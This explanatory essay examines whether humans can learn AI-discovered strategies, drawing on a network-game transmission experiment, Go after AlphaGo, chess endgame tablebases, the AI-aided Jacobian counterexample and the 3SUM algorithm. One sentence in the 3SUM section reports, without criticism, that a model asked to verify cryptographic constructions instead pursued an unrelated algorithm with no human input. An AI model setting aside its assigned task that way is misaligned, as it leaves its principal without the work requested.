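In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) asked whether people could learn a strategy from a machine and pass it on after the machine was gone. Their study included a comparison group.

The 1,155 participants played a game on small networks of 12 points joined by 30 links. Each link was worth between −50 and 400 points, and a player made ten moves. At the start, players could see only the links that led out of their current position. The natural strategy was to take the largest gain available each time, which yielded at most 10 × 200 = 2,000 points. But players could reach the 400-point links only by accepting three losses of 50, so the best possible score was 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650.

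The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of them, every player was human. In the other 15, three of the eight players in the first generation were copies of a program that had learned the game by trial and error. The program had played 20,000 rounds on 1,000 networks in about five minutes of training. People in the first generation practiced for about as long, on six networks.

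From the second generation on, each player saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing whether it was a person or a machine. The learner watched a recording of that player's moves, repeated them, and then tried the same network alone. After four lessons, the learner solved four new networks, and the next generation learned from recordings of those. No player saw the same network in more than one round, so memorizing a route didn't help.

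One of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered the strategy of accepting early losses, and four others then picked it up. People in nine of the 15 mixed populations used the strategy in every later generation, but the other six populations lost it. In the generation that learned directly from machines, players in the mixed populations scored about 405 points more than those in the human-only ones. Three generations later the lead was about 229 points, although no one in that generation had watched a machine play.

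This is much stronger evidence of learning than the grandmaster study provides. The human-only populations had the same practice and also learned from one another, so neither can explain the difference. The players used the strategy on networks they hadn't seen, as the definition of "humanly learnable" requires. However, the researchers classified each population by its best players, so a population could count among the nine of 15 even if most of its members never used the strategy.

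It is less clear how well people understood what they had learned. The researchers asked players to describe their approach in writing, and about 30 to 50% of players in each generation of the mixed populations mentioned accepting losses on purpose. Almost nobody did in the human-only populations, except in the one that had discovered the strategy. Players knew that later generations wouldn't see these descriptions, so the strategy spread through example.

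A player can write "take the losses first" without knowing that the losses lead to a richer part of the network. The experiment couldn't distinguish memorizing the rule from understanding why it works, because the researchers had removed the networks, about 9% of the total, where taking immediate gains worked better than seeking losses. Including some of these networks would be a good test, because people who had only memorized the rule would still take the losses first.

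The strategy was also already familiar to people, who accept a loss now for a larger gain later when they pay for an education or plant an orchard. The participants failed to apply it because, like most people, they avoided losses, and they had little time to find out that this was a mistake. Schut and colleagues similarly suggest that grandmasters have fixed beliefs about where to use the ideas they know. The participants' results suggest that a few good examples can overcome such a belief, at least in an easy game with no long training to unlearn.

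### Hard to find, easy to pass on, visibly better

Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine's discovery will change how people solve problems only if it is hard enough that people wouldn't have found it themselves, easy enough for them to learn and pass on, and visibly better than what they already do.

They explored these conditions in a simulation. Suppose an agent makes *K* attempts at a problem. On each attempt it tries the better strategy with probability *q*, and if it tries the strategy, it succeeds with probability *d*. The chance that it finds the strategy at least once is then

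1 − (1 − *qd*)^*K*

The simulated humans had ten attempts and tried the better strategy 1% of the time. If *d* is one in 1,000, their chance of finding it is about one in 10,000. A simulated machine is almost certain to find it without any special insight, because it has 100,000 attempts and no bias against the strategy (*q* = 0.5).

Passing the strategy on is a separate problem. If only one of eight players in a generation knows it, and each learner sees five of the eight, as in the experiment, a learner has a 5 in 8 chance of seeing the right player. If everyone who sees this player chooses them as a teacher, and half of them learn the strategy, the chance that at least one of the eight learners succeeds is about 95%. If only one in ten succeeds, the chance drops to 40%, and the strategy will probably die out within a generation or two. This may be roughly what happened in the six populations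 that lost it.

Learners also have to recognize the better player. In the experiment, they could see everyone's average score, and 87% chose to learn from the highest scorer available. In the simulation, strategies failed to spread when rewards were noisy or learners paid too little attention to them.

This last condition could be a serious obstacle for the chess concepts. If a slow plan raises a player's average result by 0.02 points per game, the player would need roughly 1,600 games to notice the improvement, because results vary so much from game to game. Without an engine to confirm that the plan is better, a player could learn it, lose twice with it and give it up.

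Only a narrow range of discoveries meets the conditions, as the researchers found when they designed the game. In pilot experiments, people found the simpler strategies without any machine, and couldn't learn the ones that required long and exact sequences of moves. The researchers therefore searched for a game with strategies between these extremes. The final game shows that machines can teach people such strategies, but not how many of machines' discoveries are like this.

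Brinkmann and colleagues cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a source of discoveries outside the range. It predicts these shapes far better than people can, but its results haven't led to new human intuitions about how proteins fold. People use it as a tool, and the researchers class its discoveries as unlearnable so far. That classification rests on what biologists have picked up from using the program, not on an experiment that tried to teach them. AlphaFold doesn't explain the shapes it predicts, so biologists have had about as much instruction from it as a chess player who sees only AlphaZero's moves.

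### Go players before and after AlphaGo

Professional Go provides evidence on a much larger scale. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, and by 2017 anyone could download a superhuman Go program and study with it. Players record their games, so researchers can compare how people played before and after.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program called KataGo to estimate each side's chance of winning after the human move and after the program's own preferred move. The decision quality of a move is

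100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human move)

If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the player's move gives 49%, the decision quality is 97. To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move in each game that made the sequence of moves different from every earlier game in their records, and subtracted that move's number from 60. A game that first differs at move 10 scores 50, and one that first differs at move 25 scores 35.

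Decision quality changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Novelty rose at the same time, as players departed from previously recorded games earlier in play. The researchers then compared the quality of new and familiar moves, allowing for differences between players and stages of the game. The table shows quality relative to that of familiar moves played before 2016.

| | Before superhuman AI | After superhuman AI |
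|---|---|---|
| Familiar moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| New moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

New moves used to be clearly worse than familiar ones, and now they are almost as good. This is consistent with players learning which unusual moves are worth trying. It gives weaker support to the idea in the paper's title, that AI improved decisions by increasing novelty, because nearly all the measured gain comes from moves that the analysis doesn't count as new. If each game has only one new move by this definition, new moves make up about one in 60 moves, and their extra improvement adds less than 0.01 to the average.

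Other evidence makes it likely that AI caused the improvement. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) studied about 751,000 moves by 1,242 professionals and also found that quality rose after the public release of a strong program. According to *Computers and chess masters*, a study of AI's effect on elite chess players, this gain leveled off at about two percentage points in under two years and was larger for younger players. The study also describes a natural experiment in which Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to such programs, didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. These soldiers are the closest thing in Go to the comparison group that the grandmaster study lacks.

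### Ideas or memorized openings?

Shin and colleagues concluded that memorizing AI moves is unlikely to explain all of the improvement among players with access to AI. They found improvement even in the roughly 60% of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by then 99% of games had reached positions that did not appear in earlier records, so players could not have memorized replies to them. Players also made better moves just after an opponent had departed from the line KataGo recommended.

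A competitive Go player disputes this in the blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, pointing out that Go players memorize local patterns, called joseki, rather than whole boards. These patterns cover the corners and sides, which hardly affect one another early in the game, so a position can be new to the database and completely routine for the players. In a practice game the author describes, the whole-board position at move 36 had been new for almost 30 moves, but both players had so far played only moves they had memorized for that part of the board.

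The post also explains why departing from KataGo's top choice isn't a sign of independent thought. Early in a game, KataGo often rates more than ten moves about equally, and professionals know many of them, so someone who plays its third choice may have memorized that move too.

These objections seriously weaken the tests, and they are hard to answer with data from the opening alone. Shin and colleagues examined only the first 60 moves of games that typically last about 240, because earlier work had found that what people learned from AI was concentrated there. The blogger thinks the important decisions come after move 60, where the earlier work found no improvement, and concludes that most professionals have learned to copy patterns without understanding them well enough to use them elsewhere.

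This conclusion also goes somewhat beyond the evidence, partly because the blogger identifies a flaw in the measure. On an empty board, the author's computer gives White a 60% chance of winning with 7.5 bonus points and 44% with 6.5, so one point is worth about 16 percentage points. Late in a one-sided game, a player can lose several points and barely change the win rate. Decision quality therefore detects small improvements in the opening but can miss larger ones later. Measuring how many points each move loses, instead of how much it changes the chance of winning, would be a fairer test of whether people's play after move 60 has improved.

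Each player makes about 30 of the first 60 moves, so an opening gain of 0.6 percentage points per move adds up to roughly 18 percentage points, or a little more than one point on the board. A one-point lead is valuable to KataGo because it makes few mistakes afterward. The lead is worth much less between two people, who still have most of the difficult decisions ahead of them, so the improvement can be real and easy to measure but decide few games.

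Newer data also suggest a limited change. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analyzed more than 118,000 games between people from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI had only a modest and short-lived effect on which opening moves players chose. This is compatible with the rise in novelty because Beheim concentrates on the first two moves, which players nearly always place near the corners. Those moves can stay much the same while later moves change.

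Human and machine play in Go have moved closer together. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a study that compared 300 years of human games with the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games. Agreement rose slowly until 2017 and steeply afterwards. In an interview reproduced in *AI Finds A Way*, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, says that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the joseki that people play, then replaced some of them with its own. Professionals studied the new patterns, which became standard in top-level play.

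Copying a pattern can lead a player to learn a general idea. Players used to learn that a move called the shoulder hit belongs on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo's move 37 was a shoulder hit on the fifth. A player who now considers the fifth line in positions that look nothing like that game has learned something general, even if it began as imitation. But someone who repeats a 12-move corner sequence because the program rates it highly may have learned only the sequence. Both changes would improve decision quality in the opening and increase agreement with the machine.

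Go players have much better conditions for learning than most participants in AI experiments, because they can check every move of every game against a strong program, for years. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reviewed 74 studies of people working with AI and found that only ten gave participants in any condition the right answers afterward. The typical study was a single session of about 30 tasks with no practice. When people got explanations from the AI but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.3 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by about the same amount, although that estimate is uncertain. These studies measure teamwork, not what people can do alone afterward, but they suggest that explanations are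 of little use to people who can't find out when the explanations are wrong.

If even years of feedback have produced mostly better openings, either the later stages of Go are much harder to learn from a machine, or players have spent their study time on what is easiest to memorize. To help separate learning from memorization, researchers could take corner patterns that AI made popular, shift one nearby stone so that the usual continuation becomes a mistake, and see which players still choose it. The test should also include patterns from before 2016, altered in the same way, because professionals may play those from memory too.

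## Whether costly machine results can be made usable by people

Go players learn from programs that are far stronger than they are but still make mistakes. For some other problems, computers give answers that we know are right. If only the computation behind these answers makes them hard to follow, people should be able to condense at least some of them into a form they can use.

### Perfect answers without a lesson

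An endgame tablebase gives the best moves, and the result under perfect play, for every chess position with only a few pieces. A program builds it by starting from the checkmates and working backward. There are at most 64⁴, or about 17 million, ways to place four pieces on the board, so computers could already complete four-piece tables in the 1970s.

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, made an endgame table for king and queen against king and rook. Books correctly called this ending a win for the queen, but a computer using the table defended much better than people do. In the late 1970s Walter Browne, a grandmaster and US champion, tried to beat it from a position that the queen can win in 31 moves. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and Browne couldn't win in time. He studied the ending, tried again, and captured the rook on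 the 50th move.

Thompson later made a table for two bishops against a knight. For more than a century, experts had believed that the knight could hold a draw from a well-known defensive setup. The table showed that the bishops nearly always win, though it can take 66 moves. In the 1980s John Roycroft, a British authority on endgames, worked with Donald Michie's group to see whether he could master this ending. He didn't master it, even though he could look up the best move in any position.

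One person's failure is weak evidence about what people can learn, but it is consistent with Michie's point that a table contains no reasons for its moves. A player might see only that one bishop move wins in 41 moves and another in 43.

Early machine learning researchers tried to extract the reasons automatically. They trained decision trees, which sort positions using a series of questions, to predict how many moves a position was from a win. The researchers chose the features carefully, so each question was about something relevant on the board. But Ai and colleagues report that chess experts had difficulty understanding the trees because they were so complex. A tree with ten yes-or-no questions on every path has 1,024 endings, and a player would have to remember which combination of answers leads to each.

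A later system limited every definition to about seven rules, an estimate of how many items people can hold in short-term memory. Its strategies covered only positions at most one move from a win.

### A list of goals for bishop and knight

Matej Guid, Martin Možina, Aleksander Sadikov and Ivan Bratko had more success around 2009 with the endgame of bishop and knight against a lone king. The win takes at most 33 moves, but many good players get it wrong. Their program learned rules from positions in the table. When the rules failed on a position, a chess expert explained what the right move achieved, and the program had to take the explanation into account.

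The result was an ordered list of goals. A player checks whether checkmate is within reach, then whether they can drive the opposing king toward a corner that the bishop can attack, then whether they can at least keep it near the edge, and so on. They pursue the first goal they can achieve by looking a few moves ahead. The list reduced a table of millions of positions to a few pages of instructions, though the player still has to calculate a little. A player who follows the goals will often take longer to win than one who follows the table.

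We know less about how learners did. The researchers showed the material to chess teachers, who thought it suitable for lessons. That is encouraging, but Michie's standard requires players who studied it to do better than players who studied alone.

Chess books had also taught this checkmate long before the tablebase existed, including the idea of driving the king to the correct corner. The expert who explained the difficult positions already had most of the concepts. Roycroft had no such help with two bishops against a knight, because experts had thought the ending was a draw.

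| Ending | Longest win with perfect play | What people got from the table |
|---|---|---|
| Bishop and knight against king | 33 moves | A list of goals that teachers approved |
| Queen against rook | 31 moves | A win for Browne at the second attempt |
| Two bishops against knight | 66 moves | No mastery, even for a specialist |
| Queen and knight against rook, bishop and knight | 517 moves | No method that players can use |

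The lengths count moves to checkmate in the first row and to the decisive capture or checkmate in the others. They may partly explain why some endings are easier to simplify. A player with bishop and knight can waste 17 moves and still win before the opponent can claim a draw, so an approximate method is good enough. A player with two bishops may need more than 50 moves even with perfect play, so an approximate method may have no moves to spare.

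Longer wins also leave more room for mistakes. A player who finds a good enough move 99% of the time has a 72% chance of getting through 33 moves without a mistake, but only about a one in 180 chance of getting through 517. This exaggerates the difficulty, because many mistakes only delay the win, but rules of thumb still have to be much more reliable in a long ending.

No one seems to have found an explanation of the very long wins in larger tables that would let a person play them. We can't conclude that none exists, because few people have any reason to spend years looking for one. The 50-move rule makes most of these wins useless in a real game.

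### From a thousand coincidences to one

Mathematicians have stronger reasons to work on explanations. In July 2026 they got a result that was hard to find but quick to check. It concerns maps that use polynomials to turn three numbers into three new ones. If the Jacobian determinant of such a map isn't zero at a point, the map can be undone near that point. The Jacobian conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the whole map can be undone by polynomials.

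With the help of the AI model Claude Fable, mathematicians found a map in three dimensions that breaks the conjecture. It sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to these three values:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. Yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so the output doesn't show which of the three was the input. Anyone who knows school algebra can check this by substituting the three points into the map. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified the example with a proof-checking program on the day it was announced (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

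These checks leave the example as mysterious as before. The mathematician Terence Tao calls it an apparent "massive miracle" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. For a typical map of this degree, more than 1,300 coefficients would have to cancel to make the determinant constant. (The post gives 1,299, but its formula comes to 1,329.) The map's three polynomials, each in three variables, have only 120 coefficients each to adjust, or 360 in total. Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the map.

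His post, dated the day after the announcement, gives a geometric explanation that starts from multiplying polynomials. Multiplying a linear polynomial *L* by a quadratic one *Q* gives a cubic. But a cubic with three different linear factors can be split in three ways, since any of the factors could have been *L*. So the multiplication can't be undone in general.

Multiplying *L* and *Q* can be undone locally if they have no root in common. A slight change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so we can still tell which root belongs to *L*. Tao requires a quantity called the resultant to equal 1, which ensures that *L* and *Q* share no root. This condition also rules out trivial changes such as doubling *L* and halving *Q*.

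Tao's formulas send all three points to the same output, which corresponds to the cubic *t*(*s* − *t*/2)(*s* + *t*/2). Each of the three points comes from one way of choosing *L*, and their first coordinates, 0, 1 and −1, are the coefficients of *s* in *t*, *s* − *t*/2 and −(*s* + *t*/2).

The pairs (*L*, *Q*) form a five-dimensional space. Fixing the resultant leaves four dimensions, and restricting the cubics to a suitable slice leaves three. A counterexample requires polynomials that relabel the remaining pairs as ordinary three-dimensional space. Up to symmetry there are three kinds of slice, and such polynomials exist for only one. Tao shows by calculation that they exist in that case, but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why.

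So the explanation replaces more than a thousand apparent coincidences with one. The post ends by recovering essentially the original formula, so nothing was lost. Readers could also try the explanation on new cases, such as products of higher degree, by predicting which slices will work before calculating. If they predicted better than mathematicians who had studied only the formula, that would be evidence that the explanation taught them something they can use.

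It is less clear that Tao's post reduced a large machine search to a short idea. Ramos and colleagues report that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. If Fable found the map through the same geometry, its work already contained the short idea, and people only had to recover it.

### How a proof got shorter

A second case has better records of what people did to the machine's result. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of *n* numbers contains three that add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps, and for decades nobody could lower the exponent. A related problem, finding the shortest routes between all pairs of *n* points in a network, seemed to need about *n*³ steps. Computer scientists had adopted both limits as hypotheses and used them as evidence that many other problems are hard.

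Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refute both hypotheses, with exponents of 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. An employee had asked an Anthropic model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, but the model instead developed the algorithm behind these results, in a session with no human input. The session produced 16 million tokens (words or pieces of words), about as much text as a hundred novels.

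The main idea is much shorter. Suppose we multiply two thin matrices, one *N* × *D* and the other *D* × *N*. The product has *N*² entries, but we want only *N*²/√*D* of them. Computing those one at a time takes about *N*²√*D* steps, and a known fast method computes the whole product in a little more than *N*² steps. The new algorithm takes about *N*²/*D*^0.063 steps.

The algorithm starts from a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, based on an identity by Arnold Schönhage. The method repeatedly breaks the product into smaller products, forming a tree. The algorithm skips every branch that isn't needed for any of the wanted entries. Each entry depends on many of the small products at the ends of the branches, so this could have saved little work. But Alman and Vassilevska Williams show that each entry shares all but one of these products with many other entries.

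They had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. They kept essentially the machine's algorithm but presented it differently, and replaced its accompanying reduction with known ones. They also added a version that answers requests for single entries as they come in. They left out more complicated variants with slightly better exponents to keep the presentation as simple as possible.

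Others soon made it shorter still, as Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, describe.

| Version | Approximate length | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix algorithm by Alman and Vassilevska Williams | 18 pages | The slightly better exponents of more complicated variants |
| Matrix algorithm by Karingula and Lovett | 7 pages | A little more of the exponent |
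| Complete 3SUM solution by Chan and colleagues | 5 pages | Shortest paths, inputs that aren't integers, and certainty that the answer is right |

The first two lengths leave out the steps that connect the matrix problem to 3SUM, so the last version is shorter relative to the first two than the table suggests.

Chan and colleagues turn a question about sums into one about combining sets, without using matrices. In binary, 5 is 0101 and 10 is 1010. These numbers have no 1 in the same place, so combining their 1s gives their sum, 1111, or 15. This doesn't work for pairs that share a 1, as most do, so the algorithm repeatedly scrambles the numbers at random, in a way that preserves sums, until the right pair is likely to have had no shared 1s at least once. For the sets, it works out a table of small cases in advance, then calculates only the larger cases that lie beneath each wanted answer.

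The simpler approach also solved new problems. Alman and Vassilevska Williams could not speed up the search for four or more numbers that add up to zero. Chan and colleagues sped up that search for every odd count, such as five or seven, within about six weeks of the original paper.

This is the best sign in these cases that people gained something they could use elsewhere, but it is not a controlled test. The researchers were already specialists, and just knowing that 3SUM had a faster algorithm may have encouraged them to look for another. They point out that a method for skipping unneeded sets was published in 2010. An AI-generated solution posted online also appears to use sets in this way, but nobody has written an explanation of its ideas.

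Researchers can use the idea behind this algorithm to design others, but a programmer would gain nothing from running it. For a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2% of the steps, and this calculation ignores constants that Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous. The simplest version of their matrix theorem also requires *N* to be at least *D*¹⁸, which is 69 billion when *D* is 4.

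### What the medallists want from a proof

In September 2026, Tao (2026) announced "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", a declaration by 25 Fields Medalists, including himself. It objects to AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. The signers hold that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding and insight.

第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarizes the declaration's account of how a solution usually comes to be understood. Mathematicians present and discuss a new proof and keep simplifying it until graduate students, and perhaps undergraduates, can learn it. Some ideas take decades or even centuries to become widely used tools. The signers complain that companies rush out machine solutions without leaving time to identify what is new or credit earlier work. They also think a machine's ideas can't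 come alive unless mathematicians develop them further.

The 3SUM proof fits this description well, except that the first rounds of simplification took weeks. Few results get that much attention. In *This is normal bad work* (2026), a guest post on Tao's blog, Sophie Huiberts criticizes OpenAI for spreading 372 results over 719 documents without proper attribution. She argues that anyone who proves a theorem must at least explain which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. If two experts spent one month on each of the 372 results, the work would take 62 person-years. Many of the results may need much less, but somebody has to find out which ones deserve the effort.

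In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, says that some mathematicians seek understanding to solve problems, while others solve problems to understand. He thinks it has been good to have both kinds.

He does agree that people learn a lot from working on a problem, whether or not they solve it. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began taking differences between successive cubes, then differences between those differences. He didn't find a proof, but when a teacher covered the topic years later, he understood it much better than he would have otherwise. Readers of a five-page proof don't have to find the idea themselves, but they miss what they might have learned while looking for it.

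Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, questions whether any one person has to understand a result. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he notes that some human proofs, such as the classification of finite simple groups, already run to thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. It may take many mathematicians to interpret a machine's proof, and he doesn't think this is necessarily a flaw. If he is right, a group could learn a concept that no member could master alone, although a chess player can't share the work this way during a game.

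### New concepts or known methods

The mathematical cases so far look more like new combinations of old ideas than concepts that mathematicians couldn't have expressed before. The 3SUM algorithm modifies methods from the early 1980s. The Jacobian counterexample, as Tao explains it, uses two classical tools, polynomial multiplication and the resultant.

In *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, Guillen (2026) sees a similar pattern in work on fluid equations. Tristan Buckmaster, who announced a major result on these equations with Levent Alpöge, gave considerable credit to ideas by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Guillen takes this as support for his view that mathematicians should take pride as a community when a language model produces a good new idea. We know from the credit where part of the construction came from, but not whether every step came from the same source.

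New combinations of known methods can still be hard to find. Alman and Vassilevska Williams knew the methods and had the right general plan, but failed. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (August 2026), Gowers rejects the idea that language models are good only at finding counterexamples, and says he has no clear account of which problems suit them. That makes it risky to generalize from a counterexample and an algorithm to all machine mathematics.

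There is also a bias toward familiar ideas. People can identify the concepts in a proof only after they have understood it, and they will probably understand it sooner if those concepts are familiar. One of Huiberts's 719 documents might contain a proof that uses a new concept but is still unread or half understood. Writers also explain things in terms their readers know. Tao says he chose to use little algebraic geometry, so the concepts in his explanation may differ from those that led to the map.

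### Which results shrink

People shortened some results by finding a part of the problem they could reuse. In the bishop and knight endgame, the same few goals apply in millions of positions. In the 3SUM algorithm, many wanted entries share the same small products. A long tablebase win might also contain reusable parts, but nobody has found them. If every move depends on different details of where the pieces stand, there may be no description of the win shorter than the list of moves.

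People also had to decide what to give up to make the results simpler. Guid and his colleagues accepted slower wins, and the computer scientists accepted a slightly worse exponent. Roycroft had less freedom, because a method that is slightly too slow can miss the 50-move limit. Whether a result can be simplified therefore depends partly on what people want to use it for. An exact record of perfect play may be impossible to compress into something a person can use, even if a good enough strategy can be.

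Whether people can use a machine's answer also depends on its form. A proof has to connect its steps to its conclusion, so readers can look for steps that repeat or that they can replace. A tablebase only lists results, so someone has to come up with the reasons.

But the chess and mathematics cases differ in too many other ways to isolate any of these factors. Roycroft worked on his ending in the 1980s. In 2026 several teams of specialists worked on 3SUM at once, some with the help of AI models, and Karingula and Lovett found their simplification with swarms of agents. With the same resources, someone might reduce the ending with two bishops to a page of advice.

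The examples are also famous partly because of how they turned out. People write papers when they simplify a result and seldom when they give up. A fairer study would draw machine results at random, say 50 from a large collection of proofs and 50 tablebase endings, before anyone knew which were easy to explain. Each would get the same number of experts and hours. The researchers would record how much shorter each result became and what it lost, then test whether people who studied the explanation solved new problems better than people who spent the same time studying the original. They would also have to publish the failures and spend more expert time on some of them, since a result that experts can't simplify in a month may be simplified within a year.
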